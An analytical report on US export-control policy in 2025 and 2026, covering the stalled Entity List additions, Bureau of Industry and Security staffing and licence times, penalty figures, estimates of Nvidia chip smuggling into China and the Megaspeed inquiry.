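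In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that Commerce was delaying the blacklisting of more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to two people familiar with the matter. The End-User Review Committee, the group of departments that votes on listings, had approved some of them in 2025. They included the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker Changxin Memory. One source said at least 75 of the companies worked on advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models.

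Less famous candidates included several Chinese companies that had allegedly supplied Russian drones found in Poland in September 2025. A third source said officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. One of the sources thought it was more important to list the obscure companies, since an American supplier has probably heard of DeepSeek but may know nothing about a small trading company.

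The additions that the committee votes for take effect only when Commerce publishes them. Commerce could therefore block an addition by not publishing it, whether it had been outvoted or had supported the addition itself. The other departments have no easy way to respond under the licensing or listing procedures.

The pause is a poor example of lost capacity, because analysts had found the companies and the committee had voted, and only the decision to publish was missing. Reuters' sources attributed the pause to Jeffrey Kessler, who they said had wanted to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. Politico, in a passage that Warren quoted, reported instead that the Trump administration had "blocked" BIS from adding the names. Both accounts could be true if Kessler was carrying out White House policy. BIS didn't directly answer Reuters'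 questions about the pause, and said it used "many policy and enforcement tools" every day, including the Entity List.

Kurland, by then outside the government, said the pause showed that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". There is also a reasonable case for the pause. China had answered the Affiliates Rule with restrictions on rare earths, and listing DeepSeek during the truce might have led China to reimpose them. A listing would also have added little to the controls on the most advanced chips, because any company in China already needs a licence to buy them. It matters more for ordinary components and chip-making parts, and for intermediaries in other countries.

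The Biden administration had also left Changxin Memory off the list, although its own Defense Department had named the company a Chinese military company.

The truce with China doesn't fully explain the lack of listings, because BIS also listed nobody in Turkey, Iran, Russia or any other country. Many of the networks that supply Iran and Russia run through China, which may be part of the reason. Staff whose last recommendations had not been acted on may also have put less work into new ones.

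BIS had resumed adding companies to its trade blacklist by 23 November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It listed six other companies at the same time, according to Pereira (2026, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

### Four additions or none

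Warren's letter to Lutnick and Kessler of 29 July 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), contradicts itself about the pause. In the body, she wrote that nothing had been added to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, and that in 2026 BIS had issued only four updates in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. In her closing questions, she asked why there had "only been four additions to the Entity List in 2026".

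There had been no additions, at least through June, according to Miller & Chevalier, Koren and Spicher, and Reuters. Warren or her staff probably confused the number of Federal Register updates with the number of additions.

Miller & Chevalier describes three rules that BIS published in the first half of 2026: a January rule on H200 sales, a January rule that eased controls on some civil drones, and a February correction to Cambodia's status. BIS issued two more in July, on the United Arab Emirates and on sound suppressors for firearms. Three of the five rules loosened controls, and none added a Chinese company to the Entity List.

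### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

In spring 2026, officials had to address whether the administration had accidentally let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips through their foreign subsidiaries.

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applied wherever the buyer was, so sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence even though sales to a Malaysian company did not. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a different section of the regulations, where it became part of a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

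That summer, the only provision in the regulations that covered the Malaysian subsidiary was part of a requirement that BIS had said it was ignoring. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), companies asked BIS whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that nothing now restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS replied with the one-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It repeated exporters' question about whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies was still in force and stated, "The answer is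 yes." BIS reasoned that it had stopped enforcing only what was new in the AI Diffusion Rule, and this requirement was older.

Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that administration officials argued among themselves during the following week over whether their policy had left a gap. BIS's formal position was that there had never been a gap.

BIS probably has the better legal argument, since the requirement never left the regulations. But an exporter could have concluded otherwise in good faith, and some evidently did. BIS seems to have allowed for this, because it told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips "until further notice". That assurance would have been unnecessary if nobody had received chips without a licence. The remote access rule of November 2026 added to the confusion, because BIS wrote there that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced"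 (BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). This is consistent with the May guidance only if the requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule moved doesn't count as part of that rule.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many chips got through. Politico, as quoted in Warren's letter, wrote that Beijing may have gained access to "thousands". Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reports that a source told the South China Morning Post the number was probably hundreds of thousands, but the article refers to chips in one place and servers in another, and a typical server holds eight chips. If the higher estimate is right, even as a count of chips, Chinese companies got several times more through subsidiaries than the roughly 36,000 H200s that were the most Nvidia could have shipped under licence by July. But that estimate comes from one unnamed person, and some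 of the sales may have been legal.

Tech Times reported that the alleged gap lasted about 18 months, but just over 12 months passed between BIS's announcement in May 2025 and its guidance in May 2026.

This illustrates the possible harm from losing staff better than the Entity List does. Whoever drafted the May 2025 announcement needed to know that an older requirement had moved into the rule BIS was setting aside, and the officials most likely to know had left that winter. A hurried press release could have caused the same confusion in a fully staffed bureau. But it should not have taken a year and an anonymous memo to get a one-page answer to a question exporters were already asking.

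### The United Arab Emirates gets a new status

Licence exceptions let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a licence, as long as they meet the conditions. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which exceptions exporters can use. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) out of two groups of countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology, and into the group with the most generous exceptions.

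For AI chips the change was narrower than it sounds. Since BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it had required licences for the best chips only for certain country groups and for Chinese-owned companies. The UAE's place in the missile group was what kept it covered. Simply moving it would have let almost any buyer there have the chips without a licence, so BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved buyers. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who they are:

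- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries.
- Two AI companies based in the UAE, which must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status.

BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that press reports had overstated the change by describing military goods and advanced computing hardware as licence-free for the whole country.

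BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran, its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its trade controls to justify the new status. Warren objected that the rule let G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, receive chips without a licence despite concerns about diversion to China. She also noted that UAE officials and companies had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. Those investments are a good reason to look into a possible conflict of interest, but they don't show that one led to the rule. The Biden administration had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024.

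Diversion is a real risk in the UAE, since BIS listed a UAE entry in October 2025 for helping to supply Iran. But the risk is easier to manage there than in China, because BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with the authorities.

BIS estimated that the change would reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. But a single application can cover thousands of chips, and without one, the other departments cannot object before a shipment leaves.

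The rule also shows that BIS could still write a detailed regulation when the administration wanted one. The rule amended several linked provisions and, unlike the May 2025 announcement, explicitly addressed the side effects of changing one of them.

### Where the government acted forcefully

The administration was willing to use export controls against individual companies. In June 2026, for example, Commerce issued an order temporarily restricting Anthropic's two most powerful models, even though BIS had declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's general limits on exporting such models. Using an order let Commerce act quickly, but gave other developers little idea of what might trigger the next one.

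BIS also imposed heavy penalties. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-largest penalty in the bureau's history. After BIS put one of the company's customers on the Entity List, it had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea and kept shipping without a licence. Its compliance staff had decided that the Korean work made the machines foreign, using a test from customs law that does not appear in the export regulations. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales.

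The software company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 to exporting chip-design tools without a licence and paid $140 million in combined penalties. BIS said Cadence had reason to know that its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. In June 2026 BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and software. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch, which had reported itself.

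These cases support Kessler's claim that he punishes violations more harshly than his predecessors did, although they concern older conduct and arose from rules and listings that earlier officials wrote. Companies were also getting less help avoiding violations. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that penalties were rising while government training and outreach slowed, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) described the same combination in November. Bosch's case shows why such help matters, because BIS blamed the company's violations partly on a compliance team too small to understand a new rule.

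Tough enforcement also depends on the Entity List, which BIS had stopped updating. Koren and Spicher counted seven export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June, six of them for Entity List violations. Prosecutors and agents can't bring an Entity List case over sales to a company that Commerce has decided not to list.

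## What the staffing and enforcement figures show

The agency that imposed those fines had lost about a fifth of its employees. Critics cite the losses as proof that BIS can no longer do its job, while Kessler cites the fines as proof that it does the job better than before. Both sides use real figures, but most are broader or narrower in scope than the people quoting them suggest.

### How many people left

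By April 2026 BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19 percent, according to data from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, cited in Bloomberg's article in TTNews. This is consistent with GAO's audit, which implies that BIS had 533 filled positions at the end of fiscal 2024.

The drop of 101 is departures minus new hires, so more than 101 people probably left. The total also includes staff in the office that screens imports, not exports. One person told Bloomberg that about half of that office's roughly 85 staff had gone. That figure makes the description "gutted" look fairer than the two departures reported in January 2026 did. If the office replaced none of the staff who left, it accounts for about 42 of the 101, and the rest of BIS shrank by about 59 people out of 448, or 13 percent.

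Warren's July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, gave a staff loss of roughly 20 percent, but that figure covered the whole Commerce Department.

Bloomberg separately estimated that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left, based on LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews. The 218 comes from a March 2024 budget request and counts positions, some of which were empty. The method misses people who left without updating a public profile, so the true number could be higher. The estimate also doesn't subtract replacements, and some of those who left would have done so in any two-year period. Bloomberg gave no normal turnover rate for comparison.

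The turnover in ten of the 12 senior posts is harder to explain as routine. Some of those posts have had three leaders since the start of 2025. The director in charge of semiconductor licensing left, as did two directors who oversaw the analysis behind tariffs. The Biden administration set up the International Policy Office to work with allies on export controls and on measures against countries such as Russia. Several people told Bloomberg that the office was completely vacant.

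### Whom BIS has hired

Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, from $191 million to $235 million. The administration had asked for $303 million. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that it aimed to have 100 more staff in place by July 2026. Miller & Chevalier reported that the bureau was hiring mostly agents and overseas officers.

If BIS met that target, its headcount would be almost back to the 2024 level, but with a different mix of people, and investigators can't replace engineers who know how to assess a chip. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that Export Enforcement had 299 positions, compared with 247 in fiscal 2024. Its budget rose from $87 million to $122 million in a year, taking $35 million of BIS's $44 million increase. That left much less for Export Administration, which had lost at least 15 licensing officers.

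The published budget figures also count positions rather than employees, so they don't show how many people have left BIS since Trump's return or how many it has replaced. Warren asked BIS for both numbers in July.

### Writing rules

A list of every regulatory change from Trump's return to the end of September 2025 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. It has 13 entries:

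| Kind of change | Number | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to lists of foreign companies | 4 | Three for the Entity List, one for a list of buyers BIS could not verify |
| Tighter controls | 2 | The Affiliates Rule, and an end to licence-free shipments to certain chip factories in China |
| Looser controls | 2 | Syria and firearms |
| Corrections | 1 | A January 2025 rule on chip manufacturing |
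| Guidance and press releases | 4 | Includes the May 2025 announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule |

Only four of the 13 were substantive new rules, in a little over eight months. The annual report lists six rules from October 2024 to Trump's return, all published in January 2025. That list understates what BIS published under Biden because it leaves out the large package of chip controls from December 2024. However, an outgoing administration hurries rules out in its last weeks, and a new one usually starts slowly.

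The two tighter controls are evidence that BIS could still write difficult rules after the early departures. One ended an arrangement that let South Korean and Taiwanese companies bring American chip-making equipment into their factories in China without individual licences. BIS said it would control the capacity and technology level of those factories. Both this rule and the Affiliates Rule also gave the licensing staff more work.

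The quality of the rules is a better test of the bureau's capacity to write them than their number, because a low number could also mean that its leaders don't want new rules. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg that staff cuts make it harder to foresee and limit the unintended effects of new controls. The year of confusion over Chinese subsidiaries abroad fits his description. So does the remote access rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for BIS and which the law firm Wiley called "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

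The empty International Policy Office probably matters most for equipment controls, which work poorly unless Japan, the Netherlands and others match them. BIS reported that it had worked with the US Trade Representative to put export control commitments into several trade agreements, but conceded that its partners' controls on chip-making equipment and components still differed from its own. After trade negotiators obtain a promise to align controls, officials still have to agree on which machines it covers.

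### Licence times and when they rose

Four averages are in circulation:

| Period | Average time | What it covers | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 38 days | All applications | BIS |
| Calendar 2024 | 60 days | All applications | BIS |
| First half of 2025 | 76 days | Chip exports to allied countries | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Calendar 2025 | 62 days | All applications | BIS |

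In her letter, Warren compared the 62 days of 2025 with the 38 days of 2023 and called the rise stark, but she did not mention the 60 days of 2024. On BIS's numbers, 22 of the 24 added days, about nine-tenths of the slowdown, came before Trump took office. This is plausible, because applications had grown by half in a decade while the number of people in Export Administration had stayed the same.

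The figure of 60 calls for caution because BIS published it in a report on 2025, when its leaders had an interest in a high number for Biden's last year. Warren was still asking for the 2024 annual report in July 2026, so outsiders could not check the 60 against a figure from the time. The comparison also skips three months because fiscal 2023 ended in September 2023.

An average of finished applications also leaves out the ones still waiting. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, decides 90 of them in 40 days each and holds the other ten for 300 days. Its average is 40 days until it decides those ten, then rises to 66. If BIS was holding sensitive applications at the end of 2025, the 62-day average is shorter than the wait exporters faced.

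The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, by contrast, lengthened the average review time. BIS handled about 84 applications a day that year, so if each took 60 days, roughly 5,000 would have been pending when the shutdown began. If all work had stopped, those would have been delayed by 43 days and applications filed during the shutdown by about half that on average, adding around ten days to the year's average. BIS said only that the shutdown slowed reviews, so the real effect was smaller, but without the shutdown the 2025 average might have been no worse than the 2024 average.

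### Why the chip industry reports longer waits

The 76-day figure comes from data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from members including Intel, AMD and ASML, the Dutch chip equipment maker. The data cover licences for chips, from older types to the most advanced, going to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Shipments to allies ought to be among the easier ones to license.

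Timing and the mix of applications partly explain the 76-day average. It covers the first six months of 2025, when BIS repeatedly imposed and lifted its licensing pause, according to Export Compliance Daily. The person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that chips going to allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a blacklist. If that is right, routine sales never reach BIS, and the average covers only a small group of harder cases.

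The 38-day figure covers every industry and the 76-day figure covers a selection of companies from one, so it is misleading to say that waits doubled. The useful comparison would be with the same companies' waits in 2024, which Bloomberg did not report.

In the CSIS survey of early 2026, 78 percent of the companies that answered said reviews had become longer in the previous 12 months, and 67 percent called the increase significant. This is hard to reconcile with a bureau-wide rise of two days. The respondents may have been unusually unhappy, or chip companies may have waited longer while exporters of other goods waited less.

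The survey suggests two causes of the delays. Some companies said BIS took a long time to assign an officer to their application and had too few staff who understood semiconductors, as one would expect from a staff shortage. Several others said that applications for China had passed review and then stopped at the final stage. These seemed to be waiting for guidance from the bureau's leaders, so more staff would not speed them up. Companies that named China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the rest, although only seven companies were in the second group.

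Even 135 days is well over the 90-day limit, so the policy on China can't be the only cause. Several companies also told CSIS that they had hired law firms to get information BIS used to share routinely. But BIS reports answering 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. The increase could reflect better service, or more exporters who couldn't work out the rules.

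### Fewer applications processed

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, including those it denied or returned. Warren said this was 20 percent below the 2019 to 2023 average. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the total fell by roughly 25 percent in one year.

The bureau's defender gave two reasons for the drop in processed applications: the shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications filed. If 30,500 is 25 percent below the 2024 total, BIS processed about 40,700 applications in 2024. If companies filed about that many in 2024 and 15 percent fewer in 2025, they filed about 34,600 in 2025. BIS would then have fallen behind by about 4,100 applications, which is 43 days' worth at the 2025 filing rate and matches the length of the shutdown.

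The two reasons could explain the whole drop, but only if the shutdown stopped all licensing work. BIS had also paused licensing for part of the spring, and would have needed to catch up fully by the end of the year. The percentages are rounded and come from unnamed people.

The delays may have caused part of the fall in applications. Some companies told CSIS they had stopped pursuing certain sales because they couldn't predict how long a licence would take, and 20 percent said they were reorganising their business to avoid controlled goods. Those abandoned sales would appear in the statistics as lower demand for licences.

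BIS has better evidence that it has become stricter. It says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, most of them to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16. Spread evenly over four years, the Biden total comes to about 390 every nine months, so approvals fell by about 96 percent. The annual report doesn't show how many of these applications BIS refused and how many it left undecided. The effect on an exporter would be much the same, but undecided applications, unlike refusals, may not reflect a judgement by BIS.

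### Budgets, agents and caseloads

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million, an increase of $215 million that the Office of Management and Budget called the largest in the bureau's history. It wants about 400 new positions, which would bring BIS to 1,077. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* breaks down most of the new posts:

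- 290 export enforcement agents
- 57 staff to work on leads and prosecutions
- 40 export control officers abroad
- 38 engineers to decide whether an export needed a licence and to testify about the technology

The 290 agents and 23 support staff would cost nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call. Kessler said the number of enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65. BIS had counted only 12 export control officers abroad the year before, so it either hired quickly or counted differently.

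The request does little for licensing. Its 38 engineers would mainly support investigations, and another $20 million would go to the investigations behind tariffs. BIS has opened more than a dozen of these in Trump's second term. Kessler told the committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" but did not say the same of licensing.

The argument for more agents rests on workload. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* reports that agents handled an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads each. The average counts a stolen-car shipment the same as a billion-dollar chip network, and a high caseload can result from slow closures as well as from a shortage of agents. But the 19 leads suggest that new agents would have plenty to do. If every lead became a case, each agent would have 45, and doubling the number of agents would reduce that to 22 or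 23, slightly below the present caseload.

### What made up the 2025 penalties

Peters, the assistant secretary who runs Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee that his office had generated $192 million in penalties in fiscal 2025 (Peters, 2026). Kessler gave a total of $324 million for calendar 2025 and compared it with $16 million for 2024. Kessler's total includes restitution and court-ordered forfeitures of money and property, while the $192 million includes only civil penalties and criminal fines.

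The annual report's appendices make it possible to take the $192 million apart:

| Case | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, chip-design tools for a Chinese military university | $173.8 million | 91% |
| Hansen Helicopters and John Walker, helicopter parts for the Philippines | $5.2 million | 3% |
| Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, power controllers for Huawei | $4.3 million | 2% |
| Integra Technologies, transistors for Russia | $3.3 million | 2% |
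| All other cases | $5.5 million | 3% |

The sum is also somewhat inflated because BIS counted Cadence's $95.3 million civil penalty and $78.5 million criminal fine in full, even though it suspended half of the civil penalty until Cadence paid the criminal fine. Miller & Chevalier's total of $140 million, which includes forfeitures, is about $34 million less than the two amounts combined.

Most of the forfeitures also came from one case. Of the $81.5 million in fiscal 2025, a court took $70.2 million from Walker, whose convictions were mostly for aircraft fraud and employing unqualified mechanics. Cadence and the helicopter case together account for about three-quarters of Kessler's $324 million.

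One or two big cases decide how a year looks. The supposedly weak years before Trump returned to office included the $300 million Seagate penalty, which was nearly as large as the 2025 total. Kessler's comparison is with 2024, an especially weak year. He is correct that BIS had doubled its civil penalties again by July 2026, but that increase depends on the Applied Materials and Bosch cases.

The same problem affects the argument that enforcement pays for itself. Peters pointed out that his office cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $279 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Without Cadence and the helicopter case, the total was about $30 million, roughly a third of the office's cost. Supporters of a bigger budget don't need this argument, because stopping chips from reaching China's military would be worth paying for even if enforcement raised no money.

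Other measures are mixed. Indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. BIS checked foreign buyers 1,840 times in fiscal 2025, up from 1,509 in fiscal 2023, despite having fewer staff. Only 54 of the checks took place before BIS granted a licence. But its warning letters, detentions and seizures of goods, convictions and civil cases total about 1,500. GAO's closest equivalent for 2023 was 1,846, though the categories may not match exactly.

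Few of these cases concerned chips. Of the 63 convictions that BIS published for fiscal 2025, 28 involved guns, gun parts or ammunition, many of them bound for Mexico or the Caribbean. Two involved chip-making equipment or chip-design tools, and none involved AI chips. The AI chip cases came later, and most are indictments without a verdict so far.

Peters also wants higher maximum penalties. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is more. He said the law on military exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. Raising the $374,000 figure to that amount would make little difference for AI chips, because twice the value of any sale above $600,000 already exceeds it.

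### The smuggling cases

Prosecutors have brought several large cases over Nvidia chips since late 2025. Most of the defendants have not been tried, and the details below are allegations.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Houston over a scheme to send $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China. In a March 2026 indictment, prosecutors accused Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, who sat on its board, and two other men of sending $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS agents helped lead the investigation. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

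In a smaller case, prosecutors in Florida say that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and shipped 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments of more advanced chips, but only after the A100s had been shipped.

*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes another case, which began with a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". Three men allegedly used it to find buyers in Thailand who would pose as the final customers for servers going to China. When one drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China, another told him to delete the reference. In October 2023 they ordered 750 servers for $170 million. The supplier's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a second order also failed.

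Arrests followed in March 2026, more than two years later. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most investigations take years, so the staff losses may not affect the number of indictments until the late 2020s.

### A prosecution and a presidential post on the same day

A few hours after the Justice Department made the Houston charges public, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Prosecutors had described the case as vital to keeping American technology from the country's adversaries. Defence lawyers then argued that Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence.

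In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material on chip export policy, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors usually have to disclose what they and the investigators working with them hold. Hoyt extended that duty to the White House, reasoning that the president and the Justice Department together make up the branch of government that prosecutes. He had indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case. The department asked him to reconsider, arguing that the communications were privileged. He postponed the trial, due to begin on 15 June, without setting a new date.

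Prosecutors have a good legal answer. The alleged shipments took place in 2025 without a licence, and even under the 2026 policy a seller needs a licence for every sale. Trump's post concerned only the H200, while the indictment also covers H100s. Elizabeth Cannon, who supervised such cases at the Justice Department before joining BIS, suggested calling a licensing officer to explain to the jury that the president's remarks had not changed the rules at the time.

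Jurors might still doubt that selling a chip gravely threatens national security when the president approved that chip on the day of the charges. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, said the government was "sending mixed messages" about the controls' importance. Cannon added that Trump had partly brought the order on himself by directing the department so publicly. If other judges follow Hoyt, defendants in future chip cases could demand records of the president's trade talks, and the government would have to release them or lose the case.

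### How many chips reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so estimates start from known cases and try to allow for unknown ones. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Chips on that scale would have supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity China gained that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

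*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a later and larger estimate. It counts smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90 percent confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

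The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so the median is roughly 18 times the largest number of H200s that Nvidia could have sold to China under licence by July 2026. At least until then, far fewer chips reached China through the licences disputed in Congress than through smuggling.

The two estimates don't show that smuggling grew, because one counts chips of any kind in a single year, while the other covers several years and adjusts for computing power. Both also rely on known cases, so they tend to rise when prosecutors bring a very large case, even if the amount of smuggling hasn't changed.

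### Better policing or more smuggling

The number of cases depends on how much smuggling there is and on what share of it investigators catch. Suppose smugglers send 100 shipments in a year and investigators catch 5 percent of them, which makes five cases. Ten cases the next year could come from any of these:

| Shipments | Share caught | Cases | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | Policing improved |
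| 200 | 5% | 10 | Smuggling doubled |
| 400 | 2.5% | 10 | Smuggling quadrupled and policing got worse |

Kessler presents the indictments as a result of tougher enforcement, which matches the first row. Peters, who helps run the agency, was less optimistic when he asked Congress for money in February 2026. He said violators were exploiting his office's limited numbers by "increasing their diversion activities", and that the problem was growing faster than its resources.

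The cases aren't enough to settle this. They also provide no information about investigations that never led to charges, including any that officials blocked, as critics alleged happened in the Megaspeed affair.

Trade statistics provide possible evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on arrests. In a September 2026 comparison, Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (*Geopolitics of AI*). A gap like this would appear if smugglers misdeclared the servers or their destination when they left Malaysia. Countries often record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, and the customs categories don't show which servers held restricted chips. But the gap of more than $3 billion covers only one route and is larger than the full amount alleged in the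 Super Micro indictment.

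## The Megaspeed case and the Nvidia crisis, November to December 2026

Claims that officials blocked smuggling investigations centre on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. BIS began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of sending Nvidia chips on to China. The inquiry became a national scandal in November 2026, when news reports linked Megaspeed's chief executive to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Huang resigned within days and later returned. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of 1 December there were no public charges or court filings, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), an entry on Public Trust Tracker, a site that logs alleged misconduct in government and business.

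### What Megaspeed could legally do

Megaspeed did not break export rules simply by buying Nvidia equipment. Until 19 November 2026, a seller could ship Nvidia's best chips to Singapore without a licence if the buyer wasn't Chinese-owned. Renting computing power to Chinese customers was generally legal too. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its rules did not cover computing capacity offered over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

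| What a company like Megaspeed might do | Did it need a licence before 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Singapore | No, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country |
| Rent computing power on those chips to Chinese companies | Generally no |
| Send the chips to China | Yes |

The case therefore depends on where the chips are and who ultimately owns the company. If the chips are still in Southeast Asia and the owners aren't Chinese, Megaspeed could have supplied Chinese developers with a lot of computing power without breaking any export rule. Agents can help locate the chips by visiting a data centre and counting them. Ownership is harder to establish, because people can own a company through several others in different countries.

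### The inquiry and the call from Nvidia's lawyer

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement about the case on 16 November and said it was partly meant to correct press reports. Most of the firm dates come from that statement, and the rest come from unnamed officials who spoke to newspapers.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce spots suspicious activity and opens an investigation | Joint statement |
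| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts the investigators | Unnamed Commerce official |
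| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help | Singaporean officials |
| Late 2025 | Commerce stops its own work on the case | Unnamed sources |

The departments did not give the value of Megaspeed's purchases or say what the agents found. Investigators asked Nvidia for its records the same month Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of diversion. He may not have known about the request, but Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

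Reporters have published two versions of what happened next. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) says that Nvidia's lawyer called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and that investigators were then told to clear any contact with Nvidia through him. Commerce has not said who gave the order. An unnamed Commerce official gave the New York Times a different account, which Public Trust Tracker summarises. In that account, the lawyer emailed BIS staff in August 2025, saying Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. According to the official, the staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

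Both versions allow an innocent explanation. The inquiry was into Megaspeed, and Nvidia held the sales records, so Nvidia's lawyer had ordinary reasons to talk to investigators. Kessler had also been restricting his staff's contact with companies generally since the spring. But if agents did need his approval to contact Nvidia, a political appointee controlled what they could ask the company whose records they depended on. He was also reportedly the official companies called to get their licences approved.

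The Commerce Department's investigation stopped suddenly late in 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Commerce paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which was running a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed. Both departments also say that Justice took the lead after the June inspection. The handover is not suspicious in itself, because prosecutors often ask a regulator to step back so that its questions don't alert suspects or complicate a trial.

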